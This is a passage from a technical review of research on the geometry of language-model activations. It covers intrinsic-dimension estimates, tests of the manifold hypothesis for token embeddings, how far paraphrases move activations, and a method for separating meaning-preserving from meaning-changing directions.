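TwoNN is known to underestimate high dimensions, but this can't account for the whole gap. For 1,800 points from a Gaussian cloud that spreads equally in all directions, a rough calculation gives a TwoNN estimate of about 150 in 768 dimensions and about 250 in 2,048 dimensions. The estimates for the activations are far lower, so the activations are not spread evenly in every direction. They could still form a flat cloud that is much wider in some directions than in others, without any curved surface.

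Schulte and Rügamer applied Gride to the last-token vectors of 10,000 Wikipedia prompts in their larger Llama, Mistral and Pythia models. They used six scales, from the first and second neighbours to the 32nd and 64th. The estimates again rose in the early layers and fell somewhat in the later ones.

Schulte and Rügamer argue that the true intrinsic dimension can stay the same or fall from one layer to the next, but can't rise. Almost every component of a neural network is Lipschitz, meaning that it never stretches a distance by more than some fixed factor. A Lipschitz function can flatten a sheet into a line but can't turn a line into a sheet. Since the estimates do rise, Schulte and Rügamer conclude that the estimates don't track the true dimension, even up to a consistent bias. Allowing a separate manifold for each kind of input doesn't explain the rise, because estimates in the image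 network ResNet-34 rose even among images of a single category.

This argument is incomplete for language models because it requires the last token's vector at each layer to be a function of its vector at the previous layer, when it also depends on the earlier tokens' vectors. Before the first layer, the last token's vector identifies only that token and perhaps its position. Attention then adds information from the earlier tokens, which can add directions of variation. The dimension of last-token vectors could therefore rise even in an idealised model with continuous inputs.

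Even where the theorem applies, estimates of dimension at a given scale can rise. Suppose 100 points lie on a two-dimensional strip 1 long and 0.001 wide. Neighbouring points are much further apart than the strip is wide, so the strip looks one-dimensional. If a layer stretches the width a thousandfold, the points spread over a square and look two-dimensional, because the width is now much larger than the distance between neighbours. The true dimension is 2 both before and after the stretch.

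Schulte and Rügamer also found what causes the rise. In the early layers, distances to near and far neighbours grow by similar amounts, which brings their ratios closer to 1 and raises the estimates. For example, adding 1 to distances of 1 and 1.2 reduces their ratio from 1.2 to 1.1, which raises the TwoNN estimate from about 5 to about 10. In later layers, distances to far neighbours grow slightly faster and the estimates fall. The ambient dimension can't be the cause, because it is the same at every layer. *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* (2025), which applies MLE and TwoNN layer by layer, gives this constant dimension as a reason to trust comparisons between layers more in language models than in image networks.

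### Clouds of activations around single words

Osman and colleagues tested how the choice of text affects the estimates. They mainly used Qwen3-8B, which has 36 layers and vectors of 4,096 coordinates, and checked the results on seven other models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. Each sample consisted of three sentences from Wikipedia and part of a fourth, cut off at a chosen word. They took the vector of that final word from each of 10,000 samples and estimated the dimension of the resulting set with Gride.

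Prepositions had a higher dimension than nouns when the researchers used 25 words of each kind, with 400 examples per word. Nouns had seemed to have a much higher dimension at first, but that sample contained over 2,600 different nouns and only about 43 prepositions.

To explain the reversal, they varied the number of different nouns from 1 to 10,000 while keeping the total at 10,000 samples. The vectors of the same noun in different contexts tend to form a cloud, separate from those of other nouns. With 100 nouns there are 100 samples of each, and the estimate depends on whether the neighbours that Gride compares can belong to the same cloud:

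| Neighbours compared | Where they can lie | What the estimate describes |
|---|---|---|
| 32nd and 64th | Both in the same noun's cloud | How one noun varies with context |
| 64th and 128th | Only the nearer one in the same cloud | A mixture |
| 128th and 256th | Both in other nouns' clouds | How the nouns are arranged |

The estimates were low in the first case, high in the third, and rose in between. The transition began where the rank of the farther neighbour equalled the number of samples per noun, a relation with no adjustable constants. Osman and colleagues found that this held at all six scales they tried, with the farther neighbour ranging from the 16th to the 512th.

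This also explains the first comparison of nouns and prepositions, which used the 64th and 128th neighbours. Prepositions averaged over 200 examples each, so those neighbours could lie in the same cloud. Nouns averaged only about 4, so their neighbours had to come from other clouds, and the two estimates measured different things.

The researchers checked directly that the clouds exist. In the early and middle layers, nearly all of a vector's nearest neighbours belonged to the same noun, even when they counted as many neighbours as there were samples available. In the final layers, the share fell to between 0.2 and 0.4 when there were many different nouns, still far above chance.

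In ordinary text, the closest activations to a sentence's last-token vector may come from unrelated sentences that end in the same word. Two paraphrases that end in different words may be further apart than either is from one of these unrelated sentences. Distances between paraphrases therefore need a baseline that holds the final token fixed. If every sentence in a sample ends in a question mark, any estimate from the last-token vectors describes variation among question-mark activations.

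### Sample size, noise and large coordinates

With too few samples, even a point's nearest neighbours are far away. In a 20-dimensional ball of radius 1 with 1,800 evenly spread points, the nearest neighbour of the centre is typically about 0.7 away. With 10,000 points it is still about 0.6 away, and reducing the distance to 0.1 would take about 10²⁰ points. At an estimated dimension of 20, then, even the nearest neighbours are spread across much of the cloud, so these samples can't show the shape of the small region where an anchor's paraphrases are supposed to lie.

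*Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (2026) uses an even smaller sample to estimate the dimension of activations that a model produces while solving school mathematics problems. It applies MLE with 20 neighbours to 50 questions with at most 30 generated tokens each, which gives at most 1,500 vectors per layer. Successive tokens of one solution share nearly all their context, so the vectors are less informative than 1,500 independent samples would be.

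Duplicate activations cause a different problem. When texts open with the same words, a model that processes text from left to right produces identical activations for those words. The distance to the nearest neighbour is then zero, and the TwoNN ratio is undefined. *Less is More* (2025), which estimates local dimension for tokens in context, removes duplicates before sampling vectors.

Noise raises the estimated dimension at small scales. Suppose we scatter points inside a wire 1 millimetre thick. If neighbours are 1 centimetre apart, the points look one-dimensional, but if they are 0.01 millimetres apart, they look three-dimensional. It is less clear what should count as noise in activations. The model computes them exactly, so the noise may be variation from wording or context that the analyst would rather ignore.

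A few large coordinates have the opposite effect and lower the estimated dimension. If 1,000 points lie on a strip 1,000 long and 0.1 wide, neighbours are typically several times further apart than the strip is wide. TwoNN then returns a dimension close to 1, although the points vary in two directions. Dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation before measuring distances would raise the estimate to about 2. It is not obvious whether activations should be rescaled in this way, since Picozzi points out that rescaling them need not change the model's predictions.

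This problem affects real models because their activations are anisotropic, or unevenly spread over directions. Bernas and colleagues describe the vectors as concentrated in a narrow cone, so that even unrelated texts have a high cosine similarity. A large component common to all the vectors can produce such a cone without changing the distances between them or the dimension estimates. Much greater variation along a few directions than along the rest can also produce one, but then those directions dominate the distances and the estimates fall. A high average cosine similarity, such as the 0.8 in Pythia, could come from either.

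Anisotropy may also make curvature harder to detect. In a model by Bernas and colleagues, each token's vector scatters around an ideal position on a curved manifold, and curvature affects the sampled directions in proportion to the samples' mean squared distance from that position. If frequent tokens scatter less, a sample with many of them will make the manifold look flatter than it is.

To check the assumption about frequent tokens, they tracked tokens' input embeddings over the course of training. In the Pythia and SmolLM2 families, the correlation between a token's log frequency and its embedding's mean distance from its average position was about −0.5. In two EuroBERT models, which are trained to fill in masked words, it was about −0.2 and 0.1. This supports the assumption for left-to-right models, but only for changes during training, not for how much an activation varies from one context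 to another.

### Why a low dimension does not imply smoothness

The TwoNN formula gives a dimension estimate for any set of distinct points, whether or not they lie on a smooth surface. The surface of a cube has dimension 2 but no tangent plane at its edges. Points on two crossing lines give an estimate close to 1, because few of them are near the crossing, where there is no single tangent line. The path of a randomly drifting particle (a Brownian path) has dimension 2 in any space of two or more dimensions, but has no tangent anywhere. An estimate of 20 for a model's activations is therefore consistent with both Mabrok's smooth manifold and sets on which the tangent claim would make no sense.

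Mabrok's two-dimensional maps of the activations don't settle the matter either. Some were made with UMAP, a common method for visualising high-dimensional data. In *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis*, Robinson, Dey and Chiang point out that UMAP and similar methods fit a smooth structure to any data, with no indication of when the fit is inappropriate. Their own test can reject the assumption that the data have a smooth structure.

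### A test that counts neighbours

They applied the test to token embeddings, the tokens' starting vectors, of which there is exactly one per token in the vocabulary.

The test starts by counting how many other tokens lie within a distance r of a given token. If the tokens are a sample from a k-dimensional manifold, the count should grow in proportion to rᵏ for r small compared with the manifold's reach. A graph of the logarithm of the count against the logarithm of r should then be a straight line of slope k. For the token "#" in GPT-2, the slope is about 53, so increasing the radius from 3.6 to 4.0 multiplies the count by about 270.

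The test rejects the manifold hypothesis at a token if the slope changes significantly, at the 0.001 level, at some radius below the reach. The authors plotted two example tokens. The line for "¢" bends at a distance of roughly 3.9, and the line for "$" bends at 3.8 and again at 4.0. None of these bends was significant at that level.

A slope can also change for a harmless reason. On a long, narrow strip, the count grows with slope 2 while the disc fits inside the strip, and with slope 1 once the disc extends past both edges. The paper therefore also tests a weaker hypothesis, that the tokens come from a smooth fibre bundle. Roughly, this is a smooth surface with the same number of additional short directions at every point, like the width of the strip. On such a set, the slope can fall but not rise as the radius grows. A significant rise therefore rejects the fibre bundle hypothesis too,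 and the paper tests for one at smaller and at larger radii.

| Model | Tokens | Manifold rejected | Fibre bundle rejected (smaller, larger radii) | Median dimension (smaller, larger radii) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 50,257 | 68 | 12, 7 | 389, 14 |
| Llemma-7B | 32,016 | 33 | 0, 1 | 4,096, 11 |
| Mistral-7B | 32,016 | 40 | 1, 2 | 48, 6 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 50,254 | 54 | 0, 0 | 108, 5 |

The test rejected the manifold hypothesis at only 0.10% to 0.14% of tokens in each model. This is close to the significance level of about 0.1%, the share of perfectly regular tokens that would fail by chance. Across the four models, there were 195 rejections, compared with about 165 expected by chance.

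How much this matters depends on whether the p-values for individual tokens are already corrected for multiple testing. The authors describe the smallest p-value for each test as accounting for it. If the individual p-values do too, all 195 rejections count. If not, most could be due to chance, but seven would stay below 0.05 after multiplying each p-value by the number of tokens in its model, a strict standard correction. These seven include at least one token from every model, such as "chemist" in GPT-2 and "clojure" in Llemma. A single genuine exception is enough to refute the claim that all the tokens lie on one manifold with the assumed reach.

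Two other explanations would still allow for a manifold. The first is that its reach is smaller than the authors assumed. They estimated the reach from plots for a random sample of tokens, and acknowledge that a manifold with a smaller reach could still fit the data. The result is therefore evidence only against a manifold with a large reach, the kind that would make tangent spaces useful for paraphrases.

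The second explanation is uneven density. Suppose a flat sheet has 100 points within a distance of 1 from its centre. If the points were evenly spaced, 121 would lie within 1.1, giving a slope of 2. If a dense cluster adds 1,000 points between those two distances, the slope rises to about 25, although the sheet is still flat and two-dimensional. In theory, even when the density varies smoothly, the slope still gives the dimension at small enough radii, but the vocabulary may have too few tokens to measure the slope there.

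The authors also argue that the estimated dimension varies too much from token to token for a single manifold. In Pythia, the middle half of the estimates at smaller radii runs from 2 to 235. This spread seems harder to attribute to chance than the small number of rejections, though uneven density could again contribute. The estimates also depend on scale. Llemma's median is 4,096, the full ambient dimension, at smaller radii but 11 at larger ones. *Probing the topology of the space of tokens with structured prompts* (Robinson, Dey and Kushner, 2025) uses the larger-scale kind of estimate when it describes a model with 32,016 tokens as having pieces of dimension 14 or less.

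Llemma and Mistral have identical vocabularies but different irregular tokens, so training must affect where the irregularities occur. The authors suggest that irregularities may also come from words with several meanings, such as "affect" and "monitor", which can each be a noun or a verb.

### What irregular tokens might do to equivalent prompts

The authors expect the response to a prompt with an irregular token to be less stable than the response to a paraphrase without one. For example, replacing one word with a synonym could move the prompt into an irregular region and make the output more sensitive to further small changes.

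They support this with a theorem on when irregularities carry through to the output. Let n be the length of the context window in tokens, d the ambient dimension, and b the dimension of some manifold that contains all the token embeddings. If an observer collects m tokens of output, with

2nb/d < m ≤ n

then all but exceptional transformers map the set of possible prompts to outputs without merging or tearing any part of it. An irregular point, such as the crossing of two surfaces, therefore remains irregular in the output.

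For Mistral, n and d are both 4,096. If b is the median dimension of 48, the condition requires at least 97 output tokens, which is possible. For GPT-2, n is 1,024, d is 768 and b is 389, so the condition would require 1,038 tokens, more than the window holds. GPT-2 satisfies it only if b is the larger-radius estimate of 14, which reduces the requirement to 38 tokens. Whether the theorem applies therefore depends on these dimension estimates, which vary with scale.

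The authors also show that longer prompts don't reliably remove irregularities. A sequence of tokens corresponds to a list of token vectors. If the lists of some length form a manifold but the individual token vectors don't, the lists one token longer can't form a manifold. In a poster, they add that fine-tuning doesn't resolve the resulting instabilities either.

Neither result measures stability, because a map that preserves crossings and corners can still change slowly near them, and an output can change sharply where the set of prompts is smooth. The paper leaves experiments on irregular tokens and the variability of responses to future work, so its claim about equivalent prompts is a prediction. A direct test would compare paraphrases with and without irregular tokens, matched for word frequency, since rare words might make responses less stable for other reasons.

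### Are activations smoother in later layers?

Mabrok argues in reply to the token test that attention and the feedforward steps organise activations onto a smooth manifold from layer 1 onwards. Three pieces of evidence support this, all from the same six models.

The first is that MLE gives inflated estimates at layer 0 but closely tracks TwoNN from layer 1 onwards. This suggests that the first layer changes the arrangement of the vectors. But the two estimators can agree on any set whose dimension and density look similar over the range of neighbours they use, including a set of crossing surfaces.

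The second is a measure of local flatness. Mabrok found the few directions in which each activation's neighbours vary most, then calculated the share of variance in all the other directions. This share was around 0.00001, so a flat space fits each neighbourhood closely. However, anisotropy could produce the same result. If one direction has a variance of 1,000,000 and ten others each have a variance of 1, the share left after removing the largest is also about 0.00001, whether or not the points form a smooth shape in the other ten directions. The measure also depends on how many directions one keeps. Twenty neighbours span at most 19 dimensions around their average, so keeping 19 directions would leave no variance over, whatever the data.

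For the third, Mabrok estimated how much the tangent plane turns between neighbouring activations and found that the turning was bounded. Any finite set of finite measurements is bounded, so this result can't distinguish a smooth surface from a jagged one. Testing whether the tangent planes converge as the neighbourhoods shrink would be more informative, but it would require far more data. Mabrok didn't apply the neighbour-counting test to later layers in any of the four experiments.

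Theory doesn't settle the question either. A smooth function can remove an irregularity, for instance by projecting two crossing lines onto one line, but only if it has no smooth inverse. Each activation also depends on many tokens, and the extra variation could place an irregular set inside a larger smooth one, as two crossing lines lie in a plane.

One-token texts give a limited argument against the idea that a model's layers automatically smooth out irregularities in the set of token embeddings. A one-token text has no other context, so its activation at every layer is a function of that token's embedding. At each layer, the activations of all one-token texts are therefore an image of the set of token embeddings, and irregularities in that set survive unless the layers happen to merge the relevant directions. However, these activations might still lie inside a smooth manifold that longer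 texts fill out.

The results of Osman and colleagues suggest that the neighbour-counting test would also find exceptions in later layers. Their dimension estimates rose when the neighbourhood grew beyond a single word's cloud. If individual activations follow the same pattern, the slope of their neighbour counts rises with the radius, and the test rejects a fibre bundle on the basis of such a rise. The gaps between clouds could cause the rise by themselves, as in the example of the flat sheet with a dense cluster. Even so, the finding makes it hard to treat 10,000 activations as an even sample from one smooth surface, especially in the middle layers, where the clouds hardly mix.

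### Local and piecewise versions

Researchers have responded to these results with weaker hypotheses. Bernas and colleagues cite the token test as a reason for their local assumption. A small neighbourhood can exclude distant parts of the set that have a different dimension. They also extend the assumption to allow a small union of manifolds in each neighbourhood.

The local version still has problems, because the token test is itself local. At an irregular token, the graph of neighbour count against distance bends at a particular distance. A smaller neighbourhood might exclude the bend, but it also contains fewer tokens, and eventually none. The local hypothesis is useful only if there is a range of scales larger than the gaps between activations and smaller than the distance to the nearest irregularity. Since the graph for "#", "¢" and "$" in GPT-2 covers only distances from 3.6 to 4.0,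 this range may be very narrow for token embeddings.

A stratified space allows for the exceptions, since its pieces can differ in dimension. *Advancing mathematics research with generative AI* (2025) describes the behaviour of the token embeddings as compatible with such a space. The low share of rejections also fits, because the places where pieces meet have a lower dimension than the pieces and so should contain few tokens. But the share would also be low if most of the rejections were due to chance. The test doesn't show which explanation is right, since it doesn't identify the structure that replaces the manifold.

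Piecewise hypotheses also need a limit on the number of pieces, because any dataset fits perfectly with one piece per activation. One piece per final word would match the clouds that Osman and colleagues found, but their results don't show whether each cloud is smooth inside. A useful test would fix the number of pieces and a lower bound on the reach of each, then check the fit on activations that weren't used to find the pieces.

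Under the piecewise version, the tangent claim can hold only for paraphrases that stay on the same piece as the anchor, such as rewordings that keep the final token. If the anchor ends in "France" and its paraphrase in "language", their last-token vectors may belong to different pieces, at least in the early and middle layers. In that case, no tangent direction at the anchor describes the move between them, however small the distance.

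## Controlled sets of paraphrases: how far they spread and in what shape

Researchers can measure how far a paraphrase moves an activation by using controlled sets of sentences whose meanings they know to match or differ. They can't measure this in ordinary text, which rarely contains several wordings of the same sentence. In controlled sets, paraphrases usually lie closer together than sentences on different subjects, but often no closer than sentences that use the same words to say something else. Two studies also describe the shape that paraphrases form, but both use models trained specifically to compare sentences.

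### Paraphrases and unrelated sentences

Acevedo, Laio and Baroni (2026), in *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs*, tested the 671-billion-parameter model DeepSeek-V3 on about 2,000 short sentences. ChatGPT wrote a paraphrase of each, such as "The rules must be followed with care" for "We must carefully observe the rules". At the best layer, the correct paraphrase ranked in the top three by cosine similarity to the original 85% of the time, compared with about 0.15% by chance. Paraphrases therefore lie much closer to their originals than most unrelated sentences do.

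To compare layers, they checked whether original sentences that are neighbours have paraphrases that are also neighbours. The score is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for unrelated arrangements. It was low in the early layers, high in the middle ones, and lower again at the last layer. The score doesn't measure how far paraphrasing moves an activation, because adding the same large vector to every paraphrase would leave it unchanged.

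*Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (2026) found a similar shift when comparing how different models arrange sentences. At first, sentences with scrambled words matched the originals better than paraphrases did, but paraphrases overtook them within the early layers.

Grammar also affects the arrangement. Acevedo and colleagues concatenated the vectors of the last six tokens in DeepSeek-V3 and found that sentences with the same sequence of parts of speech but unrelated meanings scored above 0.7 at every layer. To remove this effect, they averaged the vectors of sentences with the same grammar and subtracted each sentence's projection onto that average. This raised the success rate for finding the paraphrase from 85% to 90%. When they instead removed the average over translations into six other languages, which should capture meaning, the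 rate fell to 66%.

We would expect the rise to 90% if grammar contributes nuisance directions. But removing grammar also lowered the neighbour score for paraphrases, especially in the central layers, so grammar and meaning aren't fully separate.

### Sentences with the same words and different meanings

Unrelated sentences are an easy comparison because they differ from the anchor in both wording and meaning. In *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026) used a harder test, comparing each anchor with a paraphrase and with a distractor, a sentence that shares many of the anchor's words but has a different meaning. A test succeeds if the anchor and its paraphrase are closer to each other than either is to the distractor. If each of the three distances were equally likely to be the shortest, a third of the tests would succeed.

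In Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3, failures occurred throughout the network. With mean pooling, the success rate often dipped around the middle layers and then recovered, while with last-token pooling it stagnated or rose slowly over the same layers. Only the later layers separated paraphrases from distractors more reliably, and they still had many failures.

This seems to conflict with the high scores that Acevedo and colleagues found in central layers. One reason may be that they didn't use distractors with shared words. The models also differ. In Gemma3-12b, Acevedo and colleagues found that paraphrase similarity peaked earlier and then dipped.

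The size of the margin depends on what the distractor changes. *Representation Interventions Enable Lifelong Knowledge Memory Control in LLMs* (2025) compares a question about Bae Geu-rin's achievements in fashion with a paraphrase and with a similarly worded question about William Watson's achievements in medicine. The cosine similarity to the original was 0.98 for the paraphrase and 0.93 for the Watson question, although the Watson question shared more words with the original. For vectors of length 1, these similarities correspond to distances of 0.20 and 0.37, so the Watson question was almost twice as far away. All three questions end in a question mark, so the final punctuation can't explain the difference. Across the whole dataset, paraphrases were also closer than distractors that shared more words with the original.

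A change of person and profession is fairly easy to detect. *PAWS* (Zhang, Baldridge and He, 2019) is a harder dataset of 108,463 sentence pairs with high word overlap. A typical non-paraphrase pair is "flights from New York to Florida" and "flights from Florida to New York".

Deng (2026), in *Computation Over Geometry*, took pairs from a multilingual version of this dataset and matched the paraphrases and non-paraphrases for word overlap. Across 20 generative models, the cosine similarity of last-token vectors had an AUC of only 0.52 to 0.63. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen paraphrase pair scores higher than a randomly chosen non-paraphrase pair, so chance is 0.5.

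| Model | Cosine similarity | Classifier on separate vectors | Classifier on a joint text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.76 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.90 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.92 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.95 |

For the last column, Deng put both sentences into one text and trained a linear classifier on the vector of the final token. The AUC fell to about 0.5 when Deng replaced the second sentence with an unrelated one, so the classifier relied on whether the sentences matched. The larger models can therefore detect that two sentences in the same text mean the same thing, but the distance between separately computed vectors doesn't show it.

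The middle column tests whether some directions are more informative than others. Deng applied principal component analysis (PCA), which finds perpendicular directions in order of how much the data vary along them, and let the classifier give more weight to differences along some of these directions and ignore the rest. This should have helped if some directions carried meaning and others only wording, but it barely did. The classifier would still miss any semantic directions that lie at an angle to the principal components, and contrastive methods search for such directions.

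The separate vectors do contain information about meaning. A small network that read the vectors of all the tokens in both sentences reached an AUC of 0.68 to 0.87, but it needed 49,000 training pairs, while the classifier on joint texts needed about 1,200.

The result also holds beyond swapped words. Deng built a second set from real user questions, pairing each with a duplicate and with a different question that shared about as many words. Cosine similarity had an AUC of 0.58 to 0.62 on this set, compared with 0.80 to 0.83 for joint texts.

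These results count against the part of the formal condition that says a text with a different meaning occupies a separate region. For pairs like those in PAWS, any ε large enough to include most paraphrases of an anchor would also include many sentences that share its words but mean something else. The results don't contradict the other part, that paraphrasing a text moves its representation only a short distance.

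### Encoders trained to compare sentences

A sentence encoder turns a whole sentence into one vector. Developers usually train it to place sentences with similar meanings close together and others further apart. If an encoder places paraphrases close together, this training is part of the reason.

Generative models have no such training objective. Their final-layer vectors only have to predict the next token. *LLM-based Embeddings* (2026) points out that a sentence about a merger that ends "the deal was done" may therefore have nearly the same vector as one about a patient that ends "the procedure was done".

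In tests with distractors, Rizwan and colleagues found that encoders were almost perfect on CounterFact, where the distractor mainly changes a name or other entity. The encoders still struggled when the distractor changed only an attribute, such as a colour, or a relation, such as who did what to whom. They also found that last-token vectors from generative models did consistently worse than mean-pooled ones. Most of the encoders that Deng tested on PAWS pairs had an AUC of 0.55 to 0.65, hardly better than generative models.

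Further training can change these distances substantially. Deng trained three encoders on PAWS pairs, which raised their AUC on new pairs to 0.87–0.93 but lowered their AUC on pairs of user questions from 0.81–0.83 to 0.69–0.74. The encoders had learned what counts as a paraphrase in PAWS rather than a general measure of shared meaning.

A shape found in an encoder's vectors is therefore weak evidence about the activations of a generative model. This limits what we can conclude from the two studies of shape, because both rely mainly on all-mpnet-base-v2, an encoder whose vectors have 768 coordinates.

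### Filling the slots of a template

Bedratyuk (2026), in *Controlled Paraphrase Geometry in Sentence Embedding Space*, generated sentences from three templates. Each template has four slots with 18 possible words or phrases for each slot, which gives 18⁴ = 104,976 sentences per template. In "The minister said that the policy would bring benefits for citizens", from the first template, the slots are filled by "said", "policy", "benefits" and "citizens". The full dataset, CoPaGE-300K, contains 314,928 sentences with their vectors and the choice made in each slot.

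Many of these sentences are not paraphrases of each other. A policy that benefits farmers differs from one that benefits patients, and the medical template switches between "adult" and "immunocompromised" patients. Bedratyuk therefore describes the dataset as controlled variation rather than natural paraphrase. The resulting cloud of vectors reflects changes in both wording and meaning.

Bedratyuk used PCA to reduce each cloud to the r directions that account for 90% of its variance. The number of directions rose from 10–12 with one varying slot to 36–37 with all four. Bedratyuk then looked for an equation in these r coordinates that every sentence nearly satisfies. A linear equation describes a flat surface, and a quadratic one describes a curved surface such as a sphere or hyperboloid. The table shows the root-mean-square errors for the minister template.

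| Sentences | Directions (r) | Coefficients in the quadratic equation | Flat | Quadratic | Cubic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 (one slot) | 10 | 66 | 0.077 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| 324 (two slots) | 16 | 153 | 0.187 | 0.006 | 0.000 |
| 5,832 (three slots) | 25 | 351 | 0.284 | 0.012 | 0.005 |
| 104,976 (four slots) | 37 | 741 | 0.230 | 0.016 | 0.008 |

An equation with 66 adjustable coefficients can fit any 18 points perfectly, so the perfect fits in the small sets are not evidence of a curved surface. The cubic equation for 324 sentences has 969 coefficients, so it would also fit any data perfectly. Bedratyuk acknowledges this problem and relies more on sentences held out of the fit. On those, the flat model did consistently worse than the curved ones, and the cubic model had the lowest error in most cases.

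The quadratic fit has 741 coefficients and was made to 104,976 sentences, so overfitting can't explain it. A second encoder, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, showed the same pattern, with the error for the minister template falling from 0.732 to 0.114 in 20 dimensions. The curved equations do capture some structure in these vectors, but the template itself could have produced it.

If each word choice added a fixed random vector to the sentence's vector, the 18 vectors for one slot would span at most 17 dimensions around their average, and four slots would span at most 68. The cloud would have a low dimension compared with 768 even if the encoder captured nothing about meaning. When only one slot varies, the cloud has at most 17 dimensions for any encoder.

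Random word vectors would also satisfy a quadratic equation. Any 18 points in general position in 17 dimensions lie on a sphere, just as the three corners of a triangle lie on a circle. If the four slots use independent directions, the equation of one slot's sphere holds exactly for all 104,976 sentences. Keeping only 37 of the 68 directions would generally make the fit approximate. Even so, the points would form a finite grid, with no smooth path connecting the 18 choices in a slot.

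Testing on held-out sentences doesn't rule this out if each of their words also appears in the sentences used for the fit. A stronger test would hold out whole words, for example by fitting the surface without any sentence that contains "farmers" and then testing the fit on the sentences that do.

The comparison with a flat surface is also less informative than it looks, because PCA had already discarded the directions in which the cloud was thinnest, where a flat surface fits best. A single equation removes only one dimension, so the quadratic surface in 37 dimensions is 36-dimensional, and the evidence for a low dimension comes from PCA rather than from the curved fit.

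Bedratyuk also generated artificial vectors on the fitted surfaces. On average, an artificial vector shared 64% of its five nearest neighbours with the closest real sentence, compared with 90% for vectors made by slightly perturbing real ones at random. The surfaces therefore extend into regions where few sentences lie. Almost all the fitted quadratic surfaces were of the hyperboloid type, which extends without limit.

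### One map from sentence to paraphrase

Mazurets, Barmak and colleagues (2026), in *LAG-XAI*, took a different approach and looked for one rule that turns any sentence's vector x into that of its paraphrase x′:

x′ ≈ Ax + t

Here A is a 768-by-768 matrix and t is a fixed shift. They fitted the rule to paraphrases from a training set of 13,063 pairs of tweets, after scaling every vector to length 1. To decide whether a new pair was a paraphrase, they applied the rule to the first tweet's vector and measured the cosine similarity between the result and the second tweet's vector.

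The AUC was 0.771, compared with 0.841 for what they call a non-linear baseline. They conclude that a linear rule captures about 80% of the encoder's ability to recognise paraphrases, measured from the chance level of 0.5. But the baseline is just the cosine similarity of the two original vectors. This is the same linear rule with A set to the identity matrix and t to zero, so applying the fitted map works less well than leaving the first vector unchanged.

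Their examples show the same thing. Two nearly identical tweets about the world's eight richest people had vectors 14 degrees apart, a distance of 0.24, but the vector predicted by the map was 1.10 away from the actual one.

Mazurets and colleagues also report that A rotates vectors by a stable angle of 27.84 degrees and barely stretches them. They interpret this as a geometric constant of paraphrasing in this encoder. However, their fitting method pulls A towards a matrix that they computed beforehand from the same pairs and that can only rotate or reflect vectors. When they increased the strength of this pull from 100 to 5,000, the measure of stretching fell almost in inverse proportion, from 0.010 to 0.00025, so the small amount of stretching is largely a result of the method. The stable angle is also unsurprising, because every setting pulled A towards the same matrix.

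The reported angle of 27.84 degrees also conflicts with their report that A has a negative determinant. Their formula calculates the angle from the sum of the diagonal entries of A's rotation part. A negative determinant means that this part includes a reflection, which reverses at least one direction and lowers the sum by at least 2. The formula then gives an angle of at least 90 degrees.

Even if the angle were correct, it would be hard to interpret. Paraphrase is symmetric, so a map that turned every sentence into its paraphrase would also have to turn the paraphrase back into the original, and applying it twice should change nothing. Applying a 28-degree rotation twice gives a 56-degree rotation. If we listed every pair in both orders, the best-fitting matrix of this kind would leave some directions alone and reverse the others, with no 28-degree rotation. A rotation in the fitted map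 must therefore come from the order in which the corpus lists the tweets, or from chance.

A single map for all tweets is not a tangent map either, because it describes the average move from anchor to paraphrase. If half the paraphrases on a unit circle lie 20 degrees clockwise from their anchors and half lie 20 degrees anticlockwise, the best linear map shrinks every vector to 94% of its length without rotating it. The clockwise and anticlockwise moves cancel in the average, but the tangent space contains both directions.

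Mazurets and colleagues fitted separate maps for 15 topics but tested them on topics they hadn't been fitted to. The AUC fell from 0.978 on the training data to 0.587. This shows that the maps don't transfer, as we would expect if tangent maps vary from place to place. Testing each map on new tweets about its own topic would have been more informative.

It would also help to fit the same kind of map to unrelated tweets, since the method would push that map towards a pure rotation or reflection too. Mazurets and colleagues don't report this comparison. They do apply the tweet map to pairs of correct and false answers to factual questions, and it flags 95.3% of the false answers as abnormal. But in their examples, the correct answer is often only a word or two, such as "yes", while the false one is a full sentence. A correct full sentence might look just as abnormal, and their 10% false alarm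 rate comes from tweets, not from correct answers to these questions.

The angles between the original vectors are more informative than the angle of the matrix. Paraphrases were 44 degrees apart on average in the main set of tweets and 35 degrees apart in a second set. The baseline AUC of 0.841 means that a paraphrase pair had a smaller angle than a non-paraphrase pair in about 84% of comparisons.

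These angles are too large for the tangent space to describe the moves well. Vectors of length 1 lie on a sphere, so every tangent direction at a vector is perpendicular to it. A move of 44 degrees has a length of 0.75 and a component of 0.28 along the original vector, which no tangent space of a surface on the sphere can include. The two questions about fashion have a cosine similarity of 0.98, so the move between them has a length of 0.20 and a component of only 0.02 along the original vector.

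## Separating meaning-preserving from meaning-changing directions

The distance between two activations adds up their differences in every direction, so a large change in wording can hide a small change in meaning. Some directions, which Dasgupta and colleagues call invariant, might still respond to meaning but not to wording. They look for these directions by comparing how activations vary under paraphrase with how they vary when the meaning changes, and then swap parts of activations between sentences to see what the directions do. The swaps are fairly good evidence that some directions respond more to meaning than to wording. Several other results are hard to reconcile with the method as the paper describes it.

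### How the method finds directions

The method uses an anchor sentence, a set of paraphrases, and a set of sentences that ask something else. At a given layer, Dasgupta and colleagues subtract the anchor's last-token vector from that of every other sentence. They summarise the differences in two covariance matrices, S_sp for the paraphrases and S_sc for the meaning-changing sentences. For a unit vector v, vᵀS_sp v is the variance of the paraphrase differences along v, and vᵀS_sc v is the variance of the meaning-changing differences. An invariant direction should have a high ratio of the second variance to the first.

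There are far fewer paraphrases than coordinates, so the paraphrase variance is zero in most directions and the ratio is undefined there. To avoid this, they add a small constant ε to the variance in every direction and solve

S_sc v = λ(S_sp + εI)v

where I is the identity matrix. Each solution v is a generalised eigenvector. Multiplying both sides by vᵀ shows that its generalised eigenvalue λ is the ratio of the two variances along v, with ε added to the lower one.

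They keep the k directions with the largest eigenvalues, usually 32, and replace them with perpendicular vectors of length 1 that span the same space. If these vectors are the columns of a matrix U, an activation z splits into

z_inv = UUᵀz and z_nuis = z − UUᵀz

The nuisance part is what remains after removing the invariant part. In a model with 4,096 coordinates, the invariant part has 32 dimensions, which leaves 4,064 for the nuisance part.

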